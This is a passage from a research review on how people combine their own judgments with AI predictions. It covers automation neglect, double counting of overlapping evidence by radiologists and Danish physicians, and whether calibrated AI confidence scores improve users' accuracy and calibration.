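People moved too little in the two middle rows and apparently too much in the other two. The large moves may have been sensible, however, because applying Bayes' rule to the initial beliefs assumes they were calibrated. Suppose these beliefs were as over-extreme as those of the novices who judged blood cells in the study by Hegeman and colleagues, who had a slope near 0.28. A stated 2.5% would then correspond to a frequency of about 26%, and the right final belief would be about 50%, so even a jump from 2.5% to 32% would be too small.

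The same correction doesn't justify staying at 70%. At that slope, a stated 70% corresponds to about 56%, and the AI's agreement should raise it to 78%. The increase should be smaller if the person and the AI rely on overlapping evidence, but the overlap here was modest. Participants' initial judgments matched the AI's verdicts on 62.5% of photographs, compared with about 56% expected if their errors were independent. People who already lean toward the AI's verdict seem to treat its agreement as uninformative, though it should make them more confident.

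### Which rule describes the moves

Kovach and colleagues compared several models of how people update their beliefs. The first, which the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, modifies Bayes' rule so that a person can give too much or too little weight to either the initial belief or the new evidence. In the best fit, people gave the AI's verdict about half the weight that Bayes' rule would give it on the log-odds scale. Kovach and colleagues call this automation neglect.

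The other models need no likelihood ratio. Under the contraction rule, a person moves a fixed share of the way toward a typical belief for each verdict, such as 30% of the way toward 85% after "over 21". Under inertial updating, a person reads the verdict as a constraint that the probability is at least 50%. A person whose belief already meets the constraint doesn't move, and anyone else moves part of the way toward the nearest belief that meets it. Someone at 20% would move 56% of the way to 50%, ending near 37%. In a more flexible version, each person has their own threshold instead of 50%.

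The models' predictions differ most for people with extreme beliefs. For someone who starts at 2.5% and gets an "over 21" verdict, distorted Bayes predicts about 10%, while the others predict 27% to 29%, close to the observed 32%. Distorted Bayes captured 42% of the predictable variation in final beliefs, while each of the other models captured more than 90%. It also did worst in all 100 tests on held-out data.

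No single rule fits everyone. Compared with the flexible inertial model, distorted Bayes better described roughly a third of participants. Which model fits better may also depend on the format of the advice. "More likely over 21" is a constraint on a probability, so people may check whether their own belief already satisfies it, while "80%" is not a constraint of this kind. But Kovach and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern when they reanalyzed Agarwal and colleagues' data on radiologists, in which the AI gave probabilities. When the AI's forecast was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists moved more if it contradicted an extreme belief than if they had started near the middle.

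### Telling people how accurate the AI is

A rational user has to know an AI's record to respond correctly to its output, so disclosing the record is the obvious remedy. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, better than most humans but worse than the best. With every verdict, they also showed these participants how often the AI was right about people over 21 and people under 21, which is enough to calculate the likelihood ratios above.

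The disclosure slightly changed people's opinions of the AI but hardly changed how they updated. Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed group at 67%. The informed group's estimate of how far to trust an "over 21" verdict was about 6 points more accurate. But the two groups had similar updating curves and similarly accurate final beliefs.

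One reason may be that participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy had already guessed it fairly well, so those who were told learned little. Disclosure could do more where people badly misjudge a system. Still, participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its verdicts more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave them less. The disclosure didn't show participants how to use a general accuracy rate to adjust their answer about a particular face.

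### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

Economists have found that people underreact to new information in some cases and overreact in others, depending partly on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, invented firms that were either good or bad. Monthly stock growth varied randomly around an average of 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones. Participants knew these averages, how growth varied, and the share of good firms. After seeing one month's growth, they reported the probability that the firm was good. In another part of the experiment, they saw the same information and forecast the next month's growth.

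The percentage chance people give that a firm is good should equal their forecast of its growth, because expected growth is 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one. A 70% chance that the firm is good, for example, gives expected growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But when people inferred the type of firm, 61% of answers moved too little compared with Bayes' rule and 24% moved too much. When they forecast growth, 40% moved too little and 54% moved too much.

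The gap came mostly from shortcuts. In the inference task, the most common response was to leave the estimate unchanged (30% of answers). In the forecasting task, 20% of answers were exactly 100 or 0, as if the participant were certain of the firm's type, and another 12% repeated the growth figure just shown. Showing participants their own inferred probability while they forecast made little difference. Fan and colleagues traced the shortcuts to two features of the forecasting question: the numbers on the screen looked like the kind of answer participants had to give, and the outcome was in the future. Weakening either feature narrowed the gap.

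Receiving an AI's forecast is closer to the inference task, because the forecast is evidence about the event in question, not an earlier outcome of the same process. The face experiment is a clear case, because the person's age was already fixed and the AI's verdict was evidence about it. Most people did not change their estimates.

A percentage for a future event, such as an 80% chance that a flight will be late, also resembles the forecasting task in that the number is in the same units as the answer and the event hasn't happened yet. Both features should make people inclined to repeat the number they see. That was an error in the stock experiment, but repeating a calibrated forecast is right for a user with no private information. Extending the result to AI forecasts is a prediction, since Fan and colleagues did not study AI advice and judged answers against Bayes' rule, not outcomes.

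### People who misjudge their own ability

How far someone should move toward an AI's estimate depends on how good their own judgment is, which most people don't know. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences with the same 160 photographs and age-estimation model that Kovach and colleagues later used. In this study, the AI displayed a percentage. The researchers chose the photographs so that these percentages would be well calibrated, and told participants so. Of the 732 participants, 493 saw the AI's percentage in half of their rounds, and the other 239 always worked alone.

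All participants reported probabilities, so Caplin and colleagues could measure each person's accuracy and confidence without the AI, with confidence defined as the average probability a person gave to the answer they favored. Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. They measured each person's miscalibration as the size of this gap. This measure is coarse because someone who is too sure about hard faces and not sure enough about easy ones can have a gap of zero.

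The AI raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate on their own gained more, as in many other studies of AI assistance. Among people who were equally accurate on their own, those who judged their own ability better gained more, with one standard deviation of better calibration adding about 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points, and people with high ability who misjudged it gained the least.

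Overconfident people did relatively badly on the photographs that the AI got right, because they kept their own answers when they should have switched to the AI's. Underconfident people did relatively badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, because they accepted its answers too readily. The over-extreme user in the earlier arithmetic is a simplified example of an overconfident person.

An alternative explanation is that the calibration measure reflects ability that the accuracy measure missed. Caplin and colleagues checked this in two ways. If the explanation were right, calibration would have predicted accuracy among participants who never saw the AI, but it didn't. And when they corrected for measurement error, the estimated effect of calibration on the gain grew, though it became less precise.

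Poor self-knowledge also limited how much the AI narrowed differences in accuracy between people. The gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of accuracy was 5.84 points without the AI and 3.86 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have been 2.30 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated about themselves, because the least able participants were also among the worst judges of their own ability. They extrapolated that last figure from a regression. The experiment randomly assigned access to the AI but not self-knowledge, so it doesn't show that training people to know their own limits would produce this further narrowing.

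Participants in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues knew that the AI was calibrated, but they rarely copied its estimate. They came within a percentage point of it in only 6% of the rounds in which they saw it, and 68% of them did worse than they would have by following it every time. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, where the AI gave only a verdict, 91% of participants did worse than the AI. The comparison favors showing the percentage, but the two designs differed in other ways. Caplin and colleagues told participants that half of the people pictured were over 21, and asked for one answer per photograph with the AI's percentage already on the screen. Kovach and colleagues told participants nothing about the proportion, and had them commit to their own belief before they saw the verdict.

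## Do users count the same evidence twice?

When the AI in the face experiment agreed with people, most of them left their belief unchanged. That was right if the AI's forecast reflected only what they had already noticed, but too weak a response if it reflected more. Two experiments tested whether doctors allow for this overlap, and in both they mostly didn't. They double counted, treating the AI's evidence as independent of evidence it largely repeated. Double counting can leave people further from the right belief than they started, whereas people who only under-respond to a forecast still end up closer to it.

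Neither experiment measured whether the doctors' final beliefs matched how often patients were ill. The experiments provide evidence about mistakes that cause miscalibration, but only indirect evidence about how much miscalibration results.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026 version) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always had the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also had an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to give a percentage probability for each condition on a list. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

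To measure how the AI changes a radiologist's belief, researchers need the radiologist's probability estimates for the same patient with and without the AI, but the radiologist may remember the patient from the first reading. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients each and saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two-week break seems to have been long enough, because AI predictions from an earlier session had no detectable effect on later answers.

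Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment used the judgments of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai as the correct answers. A patient counted as having a condition if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, so a "frequency" in this experiment is how often their average passed that threshold. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

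### Were the AI's probabilities calibrated?

Agarwal and colleagues report no test of this, though they taught the radiologists to read the percentages as calibrated. Before starting, each radiologist had to answer correctly that 80% means the AI predicts the condition in 80 out of 100 cases.

Judging by the paper's figures, the AI's percentages seem to have been too high. Its predictions averaged about 31%, in a table that doesn't list the conditions covered, while the panel found the two main conditions in 14.7% of cases. The panel found an abnormality of any kind in only 19.4%. Part of the gap may come from the panel's cutoff, since a patient whom the specialists put at 40% counts as not having the condition. The radiologists' probabilities for the two main conditions were also high by this standard, averaging 23% across all four information conditions.

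*CheXpert* (2019) tested the model's calibration on other patients and reports a scaled Brier score of 0.110, which two standard recalibration methods changed to 0.107 and 0.101. A Brier score depends on resolution as well as calibration, so these numbers don't establish that the original percentages matched observed frequencies.

However, the AI was good at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it. The usual measure of this is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. AUC depends only on how patients rank, so halving every probability would not change it. A statistical combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added information to the AI's.

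### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their average distance from the panel's verdict didn't shrink, although access to clinical history reduced it by 4%.

The average effect is flat because gains and losses cancel out. The AI helped when it gave a condition a probability below 20% and did harm when its prediction was in the uncertain middle of the scale. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it and harmed those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. The harm in the middle of the scale rules out Bayesian updating with correct beliefs about the AI.

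Their measure of distance, the absolute difference between the stated probability and the panel's verdict (coded 0 or 1), is a poor guide to calibration. Suppose 20% of a group of patients have a condition. A radiologist who gives each of them a 10% probability has an average distance of 0.26, while one who gives the calibrated 20% has an average distance of 0.32, so a radiologist can score worse by becoming calibrated. The harm in the middle of the scale can't be only an artifact of the measure, though, because the radiologists' follow-up decisions also disagreed with the panel more often there.

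Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, use the same kind of measure and call it "calibration performance". They analyzed 140 of the radiologists on 15 conditions. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited from AI assistance. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

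Self-knowledge may matter too, as Caplin and colleagues found with faces. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied their method to all 227 radiologists. Across the 15 conditions, accuracy rose only from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate alone, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. That is as large as the average gain, but it loses statistical significance when Martin compares confidence and accuracy within ten bands instead of overall.

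### Two weights in one equation

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used Grether's modified version of Bayes' rule, which Kovach and colleagues also fitted:

log-odds of final belief = b × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds of initial belief

The researchers estimate the weights b and d from people's answers. Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1 and the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to the user's own evidence. A user with b below d shows automation neglect, and a user with b above d shows automation bias.

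The radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own log-odds. Suppose a radiologist starts at 50%, where the log-odds are 0, and the AI's output is four times as probable if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. The radiologist's log-odds rise to 0.26 × ln 4 = 0.36, or odds of 1.43 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. If the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist, the correct probability is 80%.

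If the radiologist starts at 80%, the same evidence from the AI takes them to 83%. That is 11 points too low if the evidence is independent of what they found in the X-ray, but only 3 points too high if the AI detected the same shadow.

### Why double counting can make beliefs worse

A user may give full weight to their own belief and too little to the AI's evidence, while correctly judging what that evidence adds. On the log-odds scale, their initial belief is x, the right belief is x + e, and their final belief is x + be, with b between 0 and 1. The final belief lies between the other two, so the user's expected Brier score improves. When the user's belief crosses the threshold for a yes-or-no choice, the right belief has crossed it too, so every change of mind is justified.

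The argument holds only if d equals 1. A user with d = 0.88 also pulls their own belief toward 50%, which can do harm even when the AI adds nothing. The shift is small, for example from 5% to 7%.

Double counting breaks the argument because the user applies the AI's likelihood ratio among all patients instead of the ratio among patients who look to them as this one does. One ratio can raise the probability while the other lowers it. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient 41%, which roughly quadruples the odds compared with the base rate. The radiologist has already found a suspicious area and puts the probability at 60%. Suppose also that, among patients who look this suspicious, the AI gives a figure near 41% to half of those without the condition but only a fifth of those with it, because it usually gives those with the condition a higher figure. The likelihood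 ratio is then 0.4, so the AI's forecast should lower the radiologist's estimate from 60% to 37.5%. A radiologist who double counts, giving full weight to both their own estimate and the AI's ratio among all patients, would instead go up to 86%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would go up to 67%.

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can lead users to count the same evidence twice. For a rare condition, a forecast of 41% is strong evidence, even though it looks uncertain, and the radiologist has usually already taken most of that evidence from the X-ray.

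### How the data separate the two mistakes

Researchers can't observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologist's unaided probabilities as a stand-in. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the panel was to find a condition, given those probabilities and the AI's. They used its estimates to calculate how much evidence the AI's prediction added for someone who had already read the X-ray, and how much it would add for someone who hadn't.

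They then fitted three versions of the Grether equation to 11,420 pairs of judgments. In the first, radiologists double count by valuing the AI's prediction as if they had never seen the X-ray. In the second, they allow for their own finding on the same condition, and in the third, for their findings on all conditions. The first version fitted far better, and formal tests rejected the other two. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, while a Bayesian would have lowered them.

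The researchers also sorted the cases by how double counting would affect them. The table shows how much the AI changed the distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of double counting on the update | Share of cases | Radiologists' actual change | Bayesian | Under-response only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
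| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

The AI harmed the radiologists in the 22.5% of cases where double counting implies an update in the wrong direction, whereas under-response alone implies that the AI helps in every row. Only the equation with both under-response and double counting reproduces the harm, but it gets the sizes wrong. In the largest group, the radiologists got worse by 3.2 points, and the equation accounts for 0.1.

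The AI's inflated percentages may explain some of the rest. A radiologist who took a displayed 40% at face value and moved partway toward it would also end up too high in the middle of the scale, even without considering whether the AI's evidence was independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues tested one simple rule of this sort, in which people report the larger of their own probability and the AI's. It fails because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a low number. Moving partway toward the displayed percentage would allow such reductions, but they didn't include that rule in their comparison.

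The estimated weights also depend on treating the radiologists' initial probabilities as calibrated. When the researchers first replaced each radiologist's unaided probabilities with the corresponding observed frequencies, the weight on the AI's evidence rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The radiologists then barely favored their own evidence over the AI's. Double counting still fitted better than the alternatives, so that finding is more robust than the finding that radiologists favor their own evidence.

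### What the two mistakes do to calibration

Double counting makes people's beliefs too extreme, and under-response makes them not extreme enough, so the combined effect depends on how much evidence the user and the AI share. The table shows the rough sizes of these effects in a simple model, which assumes a 50% base rate, a user whose initial beliefs are calibrated, and equally strong, normally distributed evidence for the user and the AI. It gives the calibration slope of the user's final beliefs, where a slope below 1 means the beliefs are too extreme.

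| Share of evidence in common | Double counts, with full weight on both | Double counts, with the radiologists' weights (0.26 and 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Half | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In this model, a user with the radiologists' weights is always close to calibrated. When about 65% of the evidence is shared, they are calibrated only because their mistakes cancel. Telling such a user to trust the AI more, without also teaching them about overlap, would move them toward the middle column.

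The same trade-off applies to accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) considers a worker who adds the AI's evidence, with weight β, to their own and ignores any overlap. If the shared fraction of the AI's evidence is greater than 1 − β/2, a stronger AI can make the worker less accurate. This is because accuracy depends on the average size of the combined evidence relative to its spread. Extra evidence from the AI raises both, but shared evidence raises the spread faster because its errors line up with the worker's own. At full weight, the threshold is 50% shared evidence. It is 85% at the radiologists' relative weight of 0.26/0.88, but 53% at the weights based on their recalibrated beliefs.

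Amin and colleagues work out what happens as AI systems improve. They define overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI gets better, because it depends mainly on which sources the human and the AI can each access. At low overlap, even users who double count benefit from the AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. At high overlap, either the human alone or the AI alone always does better than the human using the AI. At every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually performs best if people never learn to use it better.

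### Leaving the decision to one or the other

For each level of the AI's prediction, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with the AI would give the best result. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and various costs for a missed diagnosis. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm costs half as much as a miss.

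For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. This arrangement leads to better decisions than radiologists make alone and saves $4.90 per case. If radiologists were Bayesian and misses were expensive, most cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The AI did improve radiologists' judgments in cases where it gave a condition a low probability, but even in those cases the AI alone did better than the two together.

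The calculation uses the measured results of each arrangement, so it doesn't depend on the Grether equation. It treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew which cases were sent to them. But a radiologist who knew that the AI had already settled the easy cases would know something about the remaining ones. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to later work. Their policy also isn't a way to make users calibrated, because in most cases no human reads the forecast.

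### Is an expert panel a fair judge?

Every result from the radiologists depends on the panel of five specialists, whose verdicts may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reply that no better standard exists for most of these conditions. Only imaging, surgery or autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, for instance. Hospitals mostly follow up patients whom a doctor already suspected of being ill, so their records would give a biased sample.

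They also repeated the analysis in other ways, including with the average of the other participants as the standard, a lower cutoff of 30%, the panel's average without a cutoff, and only the cases where the panel was clearly decided. The pattern of help and harm persisted. But the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists when judged by the other participants' opinions, compared with 78% when judged by the panel. This doesn't settle which standard is closer to the truth, since radiologists may share mistakes that the AI doesn't make. Still, the case for letting the AI decide alone depends more on the panel than the evidence for double counting does.

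### Danish doctors and a test they know well

In the radiology experiment, researchers had to estimate how much the AI's evidence overlapped with the radiologists'. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) controlled this overlap in *AI adoption by human experts* by telling doctors exactly what the AI knew. Their 372 participants were primary care physicians from about a fifth of Danish clinics. Each read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then received a test result and answered again.

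Half of the physicians received a result from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. The others received one from an AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. Both results were either positive or negative, and the researchers told the physicians that each test detects 80% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (80%/40%), and a negative one should divide them by three (20%/60%). The AI gave no probability whose calibration could be assessed. The patients were invented, so the study can compare the physicians' beliefs with Bayes' rule but not with outcomes.

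The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after the AI's result. Among those with the AI, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Huang and colleagues call the 34% non-adopters.

The researchers also fitted the Grether equation with separate weights for positive and negative results. For the dipstick the weights were 1.07 and 1.12, close to Bayes' rule. For the AI they were 0.87 and 0.55. This is what they imply for a physician who starts at 50%:

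| Result | Bayes' rule | After the dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick rules out an infection better than a positive one confirms it. For the AI, they had the same two accuracy figures but no such rule, and they moved their estimates equally far in both directions on the log-odds scale. Physicians who responded to the AI also made this mistake. The mistake affected their decisions too, since they were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

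### Counting a redundant test

In a second stage, the physicians judged three more patients and received both results at once. The two results always agreed. The researchers told half of the physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this on every screen. They told the others that it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the second group should have updated 7.3 points more on average, because they had two separate pieces of evidence. The researchers found almost no difference, and could rule out the first group updating more than 3 points less than the second.

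Two positive results should have multiplied the physicians' starting odds by about 2.4 when the evidence overlapped and by about 4.2 when it was independent. The physicians multiplied them by about 3 in both cases, so they overshot with overlapping evidence and undershot with independent evidence. After two negative results, they divided the odds by about 4 in both cases, when they should have divided by 4.7 for overlapping evidence and 10.7 for independent evidence. They therefore moved too little in both cases, though only slightly when the evidence overlapped. The evidence for double counting is that the physicians ignored the difference between overlapping and independent evidence, but this made them too confident only when the results were positive and overlapping.

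In the first stage, some physicians received only a positive AI result. In the second, for patients with the same symptoms, they received an equally accurate positive AI result along with the dipstick result already incorporated in it. They prescribed antibiotics nearly twice as often in the second stage.

Over 75% of the physicians considered it important to see the dipstick separately. This could be justified if they read it better than the AI does, because they could then still learn something from it. Fewer than 30% believed they did, and excluding those physicians didn't change the result. Excluding the non-adopters, who might have been using the dipstick alone, didn't change it either.

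### Would real patients have changed the answers?

The physicians were judging invented patients, so they had nothing at stake and may have answered carelessly. Huang and colleagues reply that carelessness would affect the dipstick group as much as the AI group, and that the dipstick group updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Physicians who prescribed more in the survey also worked in clinics that prescribe more to comparable patients. The researchers needed invented cases to give two tests identical accuracy, which no real pair of tests would have.

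That defense works well for the comparison between the AI and the dipstick. It is less convincing for the size of the effects in practice, where a doctor can examine the patient, wait for lab results or ask a colleague.

The radiologists judged real past cases. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

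### Was it reasonable to distrust the AI?

A doctor may doubt the accuracy that a researcher claims for a new tool, and a rational doctor with such doubts would adjust their estimate less. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this explanation by asking the physicians to assume that the tool was clinically approved. They also found the same gap among physicians who had thought the dipstick less accurate than the figures in the experiment, for whom the AI should have been an improvement on the test they knew. Physicians responded more to positive results when the stated accuracy was higher, so they weren't ignoring the figures.

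These checks show that the physicians understood the numbers, but not that they believed them, and many said they didn't. Non-adopters mostly commented that they distrusted AI or didn't know how the tool worked. Such doubt is a good explanation for why a third of the physicians hardly changed their estimates, but not for why the rest trusted a positive AI result as much as a positive dipstick and discounted only a negative AI result. It also doesn't explain why physicians who used the AI ignored what they had read about its inputs.

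The radiologists, too, may have had wrong beliefs about the AI rather than reasoned badly. Experience with a tool should correct mistaken beliefs about it, but may not change a habit of adding up every piece of evidence.

Distrust of AI does seem to fade over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an approved AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. These were yes-or-no decisions in routine practice, without stated probabilities, so they show growing reliance but are little help in judging calibration. Radiologists would also agree with the AI more often if they had started to count its opinion as independent confirmation of their own.

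## Do calibrated AI confidence scores make users better calibrated?

Calibrated confidence scores usually help people choose better answers, but few experiments have checked whether they also make people's beliefs better calibrated. An AI's confidence score is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and displays 80%, it is in effect forecasting an 80% chance of pneumonia. Better-calibrated scores should help users who take them at face value, but not those who ignore them or have already learned to correct for the AI's errors.

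Users of current systems will often see scores that need correcting. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that the confidence of the models it tested exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so users can't fix the scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

### Do people choose better with calibrated scores?

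In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. After the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers counted the label as calibrated, and by 2 points where they counted it as miscalibrated.

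The study used an unusual definition of "calibrated", under which the AI had to be either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. By that definition, a truly calibrated AI counts as miscalibrated whenever it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The study therefore measured how much people lose when a label is misleading on a particular puzzle. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty between puzzles may have contributed to the result.

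In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, participants acted on the AI's confidence labels. Those who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one more readily when the AI's confidence was high than when it was low (odds of 0.46 compared with 0.14). Those who began with a wrong answer usually kept it when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. Participants rated their own confidence on a four-point scale instead of stating probabilities, and the experiment did not measure their calibration.

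An earlier experiment varied only the AI's confidence scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, before and after they saw a simulated AI's answer. People were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

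| Average score displayed | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The results suggest that people took the scores at face value. An AI that is right only 60% of the time would be less accurate than they were, so the group that saw low scores rejected a lot of good advice. The group that saw high scores accepted more wrong answers. Li and colleagues matched the scores to accuracy only on average, which is a weaker condition than calibration. An AI that displays 55% and 85% equally often would meet it if it were right 70% of the time at both scores. Participants only chose cities, so the study measured their accuracy and reliance but not their calibration.

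*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from calibration alone. The researchers trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and the repayment of loans. A standard statistical correction cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. Each participant (150 in the rain study, 175 in the loan study) saw 20 cases with one version of the probabilities. The researchers had deliberately altered some of these versions. For each case, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, and then learned the outcome.

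Participants who saw calibrated probabilities trusted the model no more than those who saw the original ones, and their ratings correlated about as strongly with the displayed probabilities. But we can't tell from this correlation whether calibration improved people's beliefs. If a participant believed every displayed probability, correcting the rain forecasts would bring their beliefs from 9 points off to less than 1 point off, yet their ratings could follow the display just as closely as before.

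Even that participant would have gained little accuracy. The correction improved the rain model's Brier score only from 0.153 to 0.142, and the loan model's from 0.142 to 0.137. A study would need many participants and stated probabilities to detect an improvement that small.

### Can users tell when scores are miscalibrated?

Most people can't tell whether an AI's confidence scores are well calibrated, at least without feedback. In the city experiment, participants practised on ten photographs and then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one were correct, less than the third expected from random guessing. Most thought the scores were appropriate, and the three groups reported similar trust in the AI.

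The participants had very little evidence about whether the AI was overconfident, however. They didn't learn which answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses. Even if a participant had seen scores of 80% on ten photographs and learned that the AI was right on seven, the evidence would have been weak. That result has a 20% chance if the AI is right 80% of the time and a 27% chance if it is right 70% of the time. A rational observer who began with even odds on the two possibilities would think it only 57% likely that the AI was overconfident.

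Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people a better chance to learn how to use an AI's confidence scores. On each of 50 trials, participants watched an animation of colored dots. They saw which color the AI said had the most dots, along with its confidence score, judged whether the AI was correct, and immediately learned whether their judgment was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the animation didn't help and participants had to work out what the scores meant.

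Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. Another AI was more often right when its confidence score was low. Accuracy with it rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model participants' learning with a linear-in-log-odds curve that converts the AI's displayed score into the accuracy a participant attributes to it. Participants began by treating a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, according to the fitted curve, people with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, and people with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%. Both groups had learned the direction of the AI's error and its rough size.

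The AI's errors were much easier to detect than those of real systems, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the condition labeled "standard," a displayed 60% covers scores between 55% and 65%. About 17% of the AI's right answers fell in that range, compared with under 1% of its wrong ones, so answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. With the overconfident AI, they were right about 1% of the time. Participants could therefore do well by finding a cutoff score above which to trust the AI.

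A 10-point error is far harder to notice. Out of 50 answers given 80% confidence, a calibrated AI would typically get 37 to 43 right, and an AI that is right only 70% of the time would get 32 to 38. A user needs a long record and prompt feedback to tell them apart, and people who use an AI to predict loan defaults may wait years to learn each outcome.

Li and Steyvers do report a form of calibration. For each displayed score, they compared the AI's accuracy with the share of trials on which participants judged it correct, and the gap between the two shrank in every group. But participants gave only yes-or-no judgments. Someone who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right should answer "correct" every time, and would be measured as 100% confident.

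### What happens when users know about the miscalibration?

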